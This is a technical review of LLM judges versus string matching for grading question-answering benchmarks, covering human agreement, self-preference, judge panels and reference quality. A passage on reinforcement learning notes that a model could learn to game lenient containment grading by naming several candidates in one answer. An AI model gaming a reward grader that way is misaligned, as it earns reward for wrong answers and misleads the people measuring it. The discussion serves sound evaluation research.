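*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on four datasets that supply a text with each question. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA have multi-hop questions, DROP requires counting or arithmetic, and Quoref requires working out who or what a phrase refers to. Eight models answered the questions, and three other models from 2024 judged the answers. The judges saw the question, the text, the reference answer, the model's answer and six graded examples, but a simpler prompt later did slightly better.

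Two of the researchers labelled the answers to 200 questions, with one person per question and some discussion of unclear cases. They discarded 39 questions because the reference answer was wrong, which left 161 questions and 1,288 answers. Discarding them makes the test easier than grading with the published datasets, where a judge would have to follow or overrule the wrong references.

| Grader | Average Pearson correlation with people |
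|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Token F1, cutoff 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Exact match | 0.22 |

Lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.3, the best of the six values tried, raised F1's correlation with human raters only to 0.45. The best judge's correlation ranged from 0.72 to about 0.95, depending on which model answered the questions.

The choice of grader greatly affected some reported scores. Mixtral 8x7B, one of the models answering the questions, scored 7% on HotpotQA under exact match and between 85% and 89% under the three judges. The judges also disagreed on DROP, where an early version of Mistral 7B scored 41% under Qwen, the strictest judge, 49% under the third judge, and 60% under Mistral, the most generous.

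The comparison probably understates how well exact match agrees with human raters. Its average covers only seven answerers, because none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the labelled sample exactly matched a reference, which leaves the correlation undefined. But in the full experiment, that model matched the reference exactly on 61% of Quoref questions and 34% of DROP questions, so a random sample of 161 questions would have contained dozens of matches. The researchers therefore seem to have drawn the sample mostly or entirely from questions where exact match had marked this model's answer wrong. Such a sample leaves out many of the cases that exact match grades correctly. It may also understate the judges' agreement with people, since answers that exactly match a reference are the easiest to grade.

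The best judge's agreement with people varied by type of answer:

| Type of answer | Questions | Answers | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 42 | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 58 | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 20 | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 30 | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 9 | 72 | 0.35 |

Answers about people's jobs are hard to grade because people often have several, and it may be unclear how many a correct answer must name. One question asks what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference answer is "actor". A model answered with five professions, including actor, which the human rater marked wrong and the judge marked right. For another question, the reference answer lists professional wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. The judge accepted "hip hop artist" alone, but the human rater did not.

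The judge was more lenient than the raters on answers about jobs, but it wasn't clearly wrong in every disagreement. When the reference said that a man "teaches and conducts" at a school, the rater rejected the answer that he was the school's band director, which many people would accept.

The figures for jobs and dates also rest on very few questions. Each question contributes eight answers, so one confusing reference can cause eight disagreements, and the perfect correlation for dates comes from just two questions. The low correlation for jobs doesn't necessarily mean low agreement. If the raters accepted 58 of the 72 job answers, and the judge accepted all of those and 12 of the other 14, the correlation would be only 0.34, but they would agree on 83% of the answers. The jobs result is a reason for caution about answers with several parts, but not a precise estimate of the judge's accuracy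 on them.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

Some research on open-ended writing has found that models prefer their own text. Ho and colleagues tested for this self-preference with four models that both answered questions and judged answers. Among each model's answers that exact match had rejected, they counted how often the model accepted its own answer while all six other judges rejected it.

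| Model | All six others reject | At least five of six reject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The researchers concluded that there was no real self-preference. They attributed this to the clear reference, which leaves the judge little room to favour its own answer. Badshah and Sajjad also found no significant self-preference when they supplied references, and gave the same reason. The 2023 InstructGPT results fit this too, since that judge scored one set of its own answers 6 points too high and the other 8 points too low.

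The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. In one case it accepted its own answer "Abigail" to the question "What is Abigail's nickname?", although the reference was "Abby". This could be self-preference or an error it would make on any model's answer. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often Llama was also the only judge to accept other models' answers. The test would also miss any self-preference on wrong answers that several judges accepted. A more direct test would use human labels to compare a judge's false acceptance rates on its own and other models' answers.

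Ho and colleagues also tested whether newer models favoured answers from older models in the same family. The strictest version of the test gave rates of 0.03% to 0.85%. They report that this effect was weaker than self-preference, but for Llama 3.1 70B it was stronger, at 0.85% compared with 0.26%. Both rates are too low to matter much in most comparisons.

### Checks reported in 2026

Several papers from 2026 used newer models than the studies above and report generally high agreement between their judge and people on a sample of answers.

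Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used GPT-5 to grade answers to three kinds of question. Some questions had one correct answer. Others had several, and any one counted as correct, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The rest were deliberately ambiguous, and a model passed if it asked for clarification or declined to answer.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, Mother Teresa's date of birth appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave full credit to an answer that included both accounts, partial credit if it included only one, and none if it missed both or contradicted them.

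*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) used questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs by one singer that were nominated for a particular award. A program paired each item in the answer with the most similar item in the reference list, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each pair separately.

| Check | Sample | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goloburda and colleagues, one correct answer | 50 answers per model | 98.0% | |
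| Same paper, several correct answers | 50 answers per model | 99.3% | |
| Same paper, ambiguous questions | 50 answers per model | 100% | |
| Pan and colleagues, two accounts of a fact | Answers from four models | 90.1% to 93.4% | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, items in a list | 3,313 items | 92.8% | 0.79 |

The 100% figure is the least informative, because on ambiguous questions the judge only had to check whether the model had committed to an answer. The other two results from Goloburda and colleagues concern correctness, but a single person labelled the answers, following the same guidelines as the judge, and the answering models had to reply in one short sentence.

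Pan and colleagues had three graduate students label the answers. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the four models in the same order as the students did, but it overestimated their rates of full credit, by 2.0 points for its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other models'. This might be slight self-preference, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

In the list study, the judge was slightly stricter than people, lowering each model's average score by 1 to 3 points out of 100. A rule that accepted an item if its word overlap with the reference was at least 0.5 reached a kappa of 0.74, close to the judge's 0.79. String matching could therefore do much of the grading once the program had paired the items.

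Small judges also did well on this task. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had a judge with only 4 billion parameters regrade all 9,045 answers from one model, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those of the 120-billion-parameter judge. This measures agreement between judges rather than with people, but it suggests that a large judge adds little when each verdict compares two short phrases.

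*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) checked a GPT-5 judge against a deterministic program instead of people. The judge graded answers to mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. It decided only whether the final answer equalled the reference, for example by recognising ½ and 0.5 as equal. A program is a good standard for comparison here because it applies the same rule every time. But it can check only answers in a form it can process, and an LLM judge is least necessary for those.

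All of these researchers were checking their own judges, often on small samples. They could adjust the prompt until it worked well, and papers are more likely to report a successful check than a failed one. The high figures show what a carefully prepared judge can achieve, but the same prompt may agree less with human raters on a different dataset.

### What the successful cases have in common

Judges agreed best with human raters when they compared a short answer with a short, complete reference about a single fact and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Each condition removes a decision on which raters could differ. A short answer has little room for invented details like those in InstructGPT's replies. With a complete reference, the judge doesn't have to decide whether an unlisted answer is also correct. With a single fact, nobody has to decide how much of an answer is enough, which was the difficulty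 with jobs.

Not every condition is essential, since Pan and colleagues used two references and three possible verdicts and kappa was still above 0.8. They prompted the judge to check each reference separately and then assign credit by a fixed rule, so each step was still a simple comparison. The list study also broke a complicated answer into simple comparisons. In that study, judging a whole list at once matched human grading poorly.

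*BLUEX v2* (2026) tests a judge on more open-ended answers, using written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The judge model, Sabiá, decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a marking scheme. Its verdicts are still yes or no, but students can express some of the required points in many ways. On 200 such decisions, two people agreed with each other more (kappa 0.82) than the judge agreed with either of them (0.69 and 0.64). Most of the judge's errors were false acceptances. The paper treats slight leniency as the better kind of error for a benchmark that ranks models, but this holds only if the judge is about equally lenient towards all of them.

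## Where conventional metrics match or beat LLM judges

The best-known cases of string matching beating an LLM judge date from 2023 and 2024. In most of them, the judge was an early model or had a prompt that didn't suit it. Newer judges usually grade single answers more accurately than string matching does, but string matching still has practical advantages over any judge, and for some purposes these matter more than accuracy.

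### Bing Chat's long answers

To build EVOUNA, Wang and colleagues asked five systems 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA in spring 2023. One system was FiD, an older search-based system that reads 100 retrieved passages and answers in a few words. The other four, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Chat, received only the question and could answer at any length. The researchers labelled the answers themselves, and a second person regraded 500 answers from each of the ten sets, one per system and dataset. Kappa between the original and second labels was 0.86 to 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.97 to 1.00 on TriviaQA.

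They then tried three automatic graders: string matching (exact match for FiD, containment for the others), BERTScore, and GPT-3.5 with a yes/no prompt. BERTScore came last on all five Natural Questions sets. The table shows the percentage of answers on which string matching and GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels.

| Answerer | Average length in tokens | Natural Questions: string matching | Natural Questions: judge | TriviaQA: string matching | TriviaQA: judge |
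|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 4.8 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 95.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| ChatGPT | 41.9 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4 | 39.9 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 82.3 | 69.5 | 89.8 | 80.9 |

The LLM judge was clearly better on FiD's short answers but clearly worse on Bing Chat's long ones. The other six differences were under 2 points. A second person agreed with the original labels on at least 95.5% of answers in every set, so both graders were well below human level on Natural Questions.

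Length explains part of the judge's errors. Its accuracy was 90% on answers of up to 35 tokens, 71% on answers of 36 to 70, and 40% on the longest. But the judge did 13 points worse on Bing Chat's answers than on ChatGPT's, although they were only 8 tokens longer on average. Wang and colleagues also blame the extra information and unusual formatting in Bing Chat's replies, even though they had already removed the source links and closing questions.

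The judge's main fault here was strictness. It accepted 65% of Bing Chat's correct answers to Natural Questions, while containment accepted 80%. The judge must therefore have rejected at least 15% of the correct answers even though they contained a reference word for word. Wang and colleagues sorted 100 of the judge's errors on each set by hand. Failures to recognise a paraphrase were the largest group for Bing Chat, at 47%, compared with 16% for FiD. Since the judge also made more errors on Bing Chat overall, it missed paraphrases in about 14% of Bing Chat's answers and 1% of FiD's.

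The judge also accepted more wrong answers than string matching did. Across the five Natural Questions sets, it accepted about 12% of wrong answers, compared with about 4% for string matching, while both rejected about 20% of correct ones. For example, one system answered that the first chief minister of West Bengal was Bidhan Chandra Roy, and the judge accepted this although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

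Other researchers soon beat the plain judge's 69.5% on the same answers, using models of about the same generation. *Return of EM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used InstructGPT as the judge and reached 88.0% on Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, against 82.7% for containment. *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (Yao and Barbosa, 2024) kept GPT-3.5 but had it first turn the question and each answer into a statement, such as "*The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed on Oak Island". The model then passed the answer if either the system's statement or the reference statement implied the other. This raised the score on Bing Chat to 88.1% and lowered it on FiD by only about a point.

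Even so, the judge's errors badly distorted the ranking of the five systems. Wang and colleagues report two conflicting sets of human scores. The table below uses the set that fits their published precision and recall figures.

| Answerer, on Natural Questions | Human score | String matching | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 65.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.0 | 57.9 | 63.0 |
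| FiD | 68.9 | 59.2 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 50.7 | 58.8 |

String matching swapped ChatGPT and FiD, giving a rank correlation of 0.9 with the human ranking. The LLM judge put the best system last and the fourth-best first, for a correlation of −0.3. On TriviaQA, string matching ranked the systems exactly as people did under either set of human scores, although Wang and colleagues conclude that no grader reproduced the human ranking. String matching kept the same order because it lowered every system's score by a similar amount, between 7.4 and 8.1 points. The judge's correlation on TriviaQA was 0.7.

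Five systems are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. One person labelled all of Bing Chat's answers and a different person labelled all of GPT-4's, so the 1-point gap between the two systems could reflect a difference between the raters.

### GPT-4 against containment, and panels of judges

GPT-4 also agreed with human raters less than containment did in one comparison by Verga and colleagues, where the systems being graded searched for evidence before answering. The table shows each grader's kappa with human raters.

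| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three smaller judges | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Containment beat GPT-4 only narrowly and on one dataset, and it lost to all three smaller judges on every dataset. GPT-4's result is surprising because it was the most capable of the four models. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using its own knowledge to decide whether answers were true, when the task was only to compare them with the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" and to ignore wider factual accuracy raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725, well above containment's. The same instruction made almost no difference to Haiku, slightly hurt Command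 R and severely hurt GPT-3.5.

The three judges on the panel in the last row grade each answer without seeing one another's verdicts, and the answer passes if at least two accept it. If each judge misgraded 10% of answers and their errors were independent, the majority would misgrade only 2.8%. Real judges tend to misgrade the same answers, so the gain is smaller. The panel beat the best single judge by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, but lost to it by 0.006 on HotpotQA.

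Verga and colleagues chose the panel's models from three companies so that no one family's bias would decide the vote. On Bamboogle, a small set of multi-hop questions, models' scores were most inflated when they judged themselves, which is some evidence of the self-preference that Ho and colleagues did not find. On multi-hop HotpotQA questions, the gap from human scores varied less across models for the panel (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) than for containment or any single judge. The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo at 2024 prices. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R.

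A later variant skips the third judge for most answers. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as the main judges and called on GPT-3.5 only when they disagreed. Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad (2025) published the method as *CLEV*. The method always gives the same verdict as a full vote, because a third judge cannot overturn two that agree. The two main judges disagreed on up to 20% of TriviaQA answers and up to 44% of answers from FreshQA, which has many questions about recent events.

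This panel improved more on its individual judges than Verga and colleagues' panel did. On Llama's answers to Natural Questions, for example, the three judges had kappas of 0.74 to 0.83 with the majority vote of three human raters, while the panel had a kappa of 0.93.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested three cheap judges on 1,000 proofs. Passing a proof only when all three accepted it gave the highest precision, and a majority vote gave the highest recall. The unanimous rule's lead over the best single judge was within the margin of error, so a panel may add little when one of its members is strong.

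### Whether the advantage survives with newer judges

Containment no longer beats most judges on single answers. Badshah and Sajjad compared it with five LLM judges on four datasets and four answerers, and its kappa was lower than every judge's in all 16 combinations of dataset and answerer. On Natural Questions, containment's kappa was 0.37 to 0.48, while the individual judges' was 0.73 to 0.90. Containment did much better on that dataset in Verga and colleagues' test, perhaps because their answerers were given retrieved text and reused its wording.

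A conventional metric beat every individual judge in one case, Llama's TriviaQA answers, where BERTScore reached a kappa of 0.56 and the best judge reached 0.55. Most of these answers were correct, which makes kappa unstable, and BERTScore did poorly in almost every other case.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with answers from 36 models on 15 tasks. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. A program extracted this answer and compared it with the reference, using exact match for multiple-choice questions, ROUGE-L for answers found in a text and a dedicated checker for mathematics.

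| Grader | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | DROP | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and matching | 75.6 | 72.3 | 77.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 70.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| JudgeLM 33B, a model trained for judging in 2023 | 42.2 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 86.3 | 81.1 | 89.5 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 81.1 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| Trained BERT-style grader | 90.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |

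Matching beat the smallest judge and JudgeLM on 14 of the 15 tasks each, but lost to Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on all 15. These results measure agreement with another LLM, Nemotron Super, which may slightly favour LLM judges. But Nemotron agreed with human raters on 97.5% of 3,212 checks, so its mistakes cannot explain gaps of 10 points.

The last row is a conventional metric by this report's definition, since it involves no prompting. The researchers trained this 210-million-parameter model on about a million graded answers, and it takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor. Nemotron supplied both the training labels and the test labels, so the comparison favors the small model. Even so, a small trained grader looks more competitive with current LLM judges than string matching does.

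The 2026 FactForm comparison had a similar result. The yes/no judge did better than containment, but not overwhelmingly, with a balanced error of 0.112 compared with 0.171.

Researchers on two other projects from 2026 tried a current LLM judge but kept string matching as their main grader. *ReCoQA* (2026) asks questions about real estate, many of which require an exact number or a complete list. GPT-OSS-120B, as judge, scored four models within 0.31 points of exact match and ranked them the same way. When the researchers read its verdicts, they found that it rejected correct lists in a different order and accepted answers to "how many" questions that listed the items without giving the number. The judge added little to the scores when the answers had such a fixed form, though similar totals do not prove that exact match was right on each answer, because errors in opposite directions cancel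 out.

*Not One Belief* (2026) set an accuracy requirement for its LLM judge in advance. The judge did not meet it, so containment remained the main grading method, with the judge's scores reported alongside. An answer passes if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, so "Tulsa" passes against "Tulsa, Oklahoma", but presumably so does "Oklahoma". The researchers supplemented this string matching by searching for answers that name the reference only to deny it, and by having an LLM read one model's long answers in full.

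### What string matching still offers

String matching gives the same result every time if the references and normalisation code stay the same, whereas an LLM judge's results may vary. In the study of mathematical proofs, scores from single cheap judges varied by about 2 points between runs, partly through ordinary randomness and perhaps partly because different companies' servers handled the requests. Commercial models also change over time, which *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs* (Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin, 2024) identifies as an obstacle to reproducing results. String matching is therefore the better choice for comparing a new model with scores from years ago, or for detecting an improvement smaller than the judge's own variation. Fixing the version of an open-weight judge solves part of this problem.

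A string-matching program also scores every answer. When an LLM judge leaves some unscored, as GPT-6.1 Terra did in Feng and colleagues' tests, someone has to review those answers or exclude them. This matters most in pipelines that nobody supervises.

Badshah and Sajjad found only 11 false acceptances among 7,500 verdicts by containment. Avoiding false acceptances matters most when a grader supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on questions and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. If the grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training will encourage the model to give more of them. *StudyBench* (2026), a project on olympiad-style problems, uses only a strict rule-based checker for the training reward and reserves an LLM judge for its leaderboard.

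Exact match is safer than containment for this purpose, because a model could learn to satisfy containment by naming several candidates in one answer. The judge prompt that Goloburda and colleagues used marks such "X or Y" answers as incorrect unless all the candidates are right. Containment's low rate of false acceptances was measured on models that had no incentive to exploit it.

Cost is a weaker reason to use conventional metrics than it used to be. In 2024, Lee and colleagues paid about $0.50 to have an LLM judge grade one model's 3,020 answers to Natural Questions. Few researchers would choose a less accurate grader to save so little. But training can require grades for millions of answers, and the time an LLM judge takes may then matter as much as its price.

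String matching often ranks models well too, as it did on EVOUNA and in Thakur and colleagues' study, so it is adequate for tracking one model across versions if the model's style of answering stays the same. It is a poor way to measure accuracy because it nearly always understates the share of questions a model answers correctly.

Matching ranks models unreliably when they write differently. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' comparison, it moved Qwen 3 32B down 18 places out of 36 on multiple-choice questions, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B rose 6. Llama 3 70B lost 30 points on mathematics, 29 of them because the program could not find its final answer. Verga and colleagues noticed that containment penalised Cohere's models for writing dates in the British or Canadian style, because the references used the American style.

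### Combining string matching with a judge

Because string matching rarely accepts a wrong answer, researchers can trust most of its acceptances and send only its rejections to an LLM judge. This saves more grading when more answers match. On EVOUNA's Natural Questions sets, string matching accepted 51% to 65% of answers, so a judge would have needed to grade only the remaining 35% to 49%. On *StudyBench*, rule-based grading accepted 11% of 6,720 answers from one model, and the judge graded the rest, accepting 29% of them.

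In this arrangement, an answer passes if either grader accepts it, so the combination rejects no more correct answers than either grader alone but accepts at least as many wrong ones. It works well when the judge is strict. The published figures imply that containment followed by the GPT-3.5 judge would have graded at least 80% of Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions correctly, compared with 69.5% for the judge alone.

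Running a rule-based check first does not stop a lenient LLM judge from accepting wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples from mathematics in which rule-based checkers rejected correct answers over formatting, while OpenAI's o3 accepted an incomplete set of solutions.

Combining rule-based checks with a language model has worked on short factual answers and mathematics. In *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025), exact match followed by a model of 4 billion parameters reached over 90% precision and recall. Replacing the small model with one of 235 billion parameters made little difference. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), adding a model to a rule-based mathematics checker raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. The combination sometimes had better recall than the model alone, because small models could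 reason their way to rejecting simple correct answers that the rules accepted.

A language model can also expand the reference answers and leave the grading to string matching. In *Return of EM*, Lee and colleagues had InstructGPT list other ways to write each reference answer, such as "2 hours and 18 minutes" for "138 minutes" or "Mike Evans" for "Michael Evans". A program identified the type of answer, such as person, date or quantity, and the prompt included eight examples for that type. They then graded answers by containment against the longer list.

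| Grader, average agreement with people over EVOUNA's five systems | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, original references | 84.1% | 86.8% |
| Containment, expanded without examples | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Containment, expanded with examples for each type | 87.9% | 92.8% |
| InstructGPT as judge | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The expanded lists almost matched the judge on Natural Questions but not on TriviaQA. Expansion without examples made grading of Natural Questions worse than no expansion, presumably because some of the added entries were too loose. TriviaQA already offers a list of alternative names from Wikipedia, which brought containment to 91.6% without a language model. Wang and colleagues probably used this list too, because their string-matching figures for TriviaQA are almost identical to those Lee and colleagues got with it. That would explain why string matching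 did so much better on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions.

Expanding the answer list for Natural Questions cost $1.93, about as much as having the judge grade four models, and anyone can reuse the list. Errors are also easier to trace, because a wrong verdict can be traced to a missing or mistaken entry. Lee and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the judge disagreed with the human label. They could find no sensible reason for 84% of the judge's verdicts, and in the other 16% the human label was wrong.

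The method only adds new wordings of known answers, so "Columbus" would still fail to match a list that contains only wordings of "Cleveland."

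## Reference answers, the judge's own knowledge and retrieved evidence

A judge can compare an answer with the reference, rely on what it learned in training, or consult evidence supplied with the question, such as a Wikipedia passage. These methods usually lead to the same verdict, but they differ when the reference is wrong, out of date or incomplete, or when the judge is mistaken.

The earlier example of Ohio's largest city is a simple case: "Columbus" is true, but the references list only Cleveland.

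| Source | Verdict on "Columbus" | When this source misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Incorrect | The reference is wrong, out of date or incomplete |
| Judge's own knowledge | Correct, if the judge has learned the current ranking | The fact is obscure or recent, or the problem is too hard for the judge |
| Retrieved evidence | Correct | The source is missing, wrong or loosely worded |

In practice, a judge combines the reference answers with its own knowledge, because it cannot set aside what it learned in training. Feng and colleagues tried this answer on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The yes/no judge gave it 0 when it had only the references, but the same model gave it full marks when it also had a short note drawn from Wikipedia.

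### Grading without an answer key

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compare a judge without a reference to a student who grades an exam without the answer key. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Forty were mathematics and reasoning problems from MT-Bench, and the other 160 were new questions on business and finance, each of which took about an hour to create. Three people graded each response, marking it incorrect if any step was wrong. The researchers dropped responses without a clear majority verdict, which left 1,036.

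Five of the six models then graded the responses. Because these judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. Each judge graded with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with one that a person had written or corrected. The table gives kappa with the human raters.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
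|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. A reference they wrote themselves rarely helped much, presumably because it tended to repeat the mistake. A human reference raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81, so these questions were not simply harder to grade. The judges did badly without one because they could not work out the right answer themselves.

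This problem is hard to see in overall agreement when the judge can answer most of the questions. It also makes the reference matter more than the choice of judge. Across all the questions, the small Qwen model with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52.

The figures have two weaknesses. GPT-4o got relatively few questions wrong, so its kappas on those questions are uncertain by 0.13 to 0.15 either way. The human raters also saw the human references and were told to grade as if they were correct, so some of the gain may come from the judge and raters using the same references. Experts had checked each business reference at least twice, so this probably affects the grading of final answers less than decisions about which steps are wrong.

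These judges are also old, and current models could probably answer many of the questions. But a benchmark that separates the best current models must include questions many of them get wrong, and a judge of similar ability will get many of those wrong too.

Judges without a reference tend to be lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they can be too generous, as reported in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used 12 judges and 5,000 prompts with general requests, and found that ratings bunched near the top of the scale and changed from run to run. Most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with, so most get high marks.

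### What a bad reference does

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. MT-Bench came with references written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). In its reference, GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The area is actually 3, so a judge that follows this reference will reject every correct response.

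To measure the damage, the researchers edited good references so that they reached a wrong answer in the same style. They also tried references taken at random from other questions. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the kappas were:

| Reference | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Written or corrected by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
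| None | 0.46 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference was much worse than no reference, while an irrelevant one did no harm. The gap between the top two rows was not statistically significant, so people may only need to check a model's answers, which is usually quicker than writing their own.

Judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses, and the gap was largest when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. Human-written references narrowed the gap, which fits the earlier finding that judges with clear references show little self-preference. The word "preference" may be misleading, though. A judge whose knowledge is wrong on a question will accept the matching wrong answer from any model, and that answer is most likely to appear in the judge's own responses.

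### Giving the judge evidence

Evidence can replace a missing reference or fill the gaps in an incomplete one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them contained a price range per square foot.

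On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for judging whether a source supports a claim, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, where chance is 0.5. The judges differed in price by a factor of 10 or more, but the worst judge with the source scored well above the best one without it.

With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints by about two-thirds. References helped on questions with a single answer, but when judges checked news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A news story has many acceptable summaries, and a judge given one may treat any difference from it as an error.

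Most of these tests measure whether a text is faithful to a source, which is not quite the same as whether an answer is true. The source was also usually the one the answering system had used, whereas a grader of trivia answers has to find its own source.

### FactForm

Feng and colleagues designed a grader, FactForm, that uses three sources in a fixed order. If an answer matches the reference, FactForm accepts the answer. If there is no match, it checks evidence from Wikipedia, and if the evidence does not settle the matter, it can use the judge's own knowledge.

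The order comes from an analysis of errors on 624 answers. A yes/no judge given only the references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with a reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but the lack of a match was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

In the first step, retrieval, a language model reads the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A program keeps about 4,000 characters from the results, choosing the paragraphs that share the most words with the question and the searches. The model then condenses these paragraphs into a note of at most six sentences, or reports that they do not answer the question, as it did for 212 of the 998 questions in the main test. The model is not given the answer being graded at this stage, so a persuasive wrong answer cannot influence the search.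 The same note is used for every answer to a question.

The judge then fills in a multiple-choice form that records whether the answer commits to one candidate, how that candidate relates to the references, what the note implies about it and, if necessary, the judge's own assessment. A program turns these choices into a form score, *B*.

| Path through the form | Form score |
|---|---|
| Matches a reference, or is more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
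| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Gives only some of the items requested, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, note silent, judge believes it correct | 0.75 |
| Same, but judge unsure | 0.5 |
| Same, but judge believes it incorrect | 0 |
| Offers several candidates without choosing | 0.25 |
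| No real answer | 0 |

If the answer also makes a false statement about the very thing asked, the program multiplies *B* by 0.25. Finally, the judge estimates the probability *h* that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the score is

*s* = 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*

"Columbus" differs from the references, but the note supports it, so *B* is 1 and the final score rounds to 1.00. If the note had neither supported nor contradicted the answer, and the judge had rated it likely to be correct (*h* = 0.9), the score would have been 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.765.

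The researchers chose the form scores by hand, but changing them had little effect on the balanced error, which stayed between 0.073 and 0.081 across 729 alternative versions of the table. The 10% weight on *h* separates answers that took the same path, which helps in ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct.

### How FactForm compared with other graders

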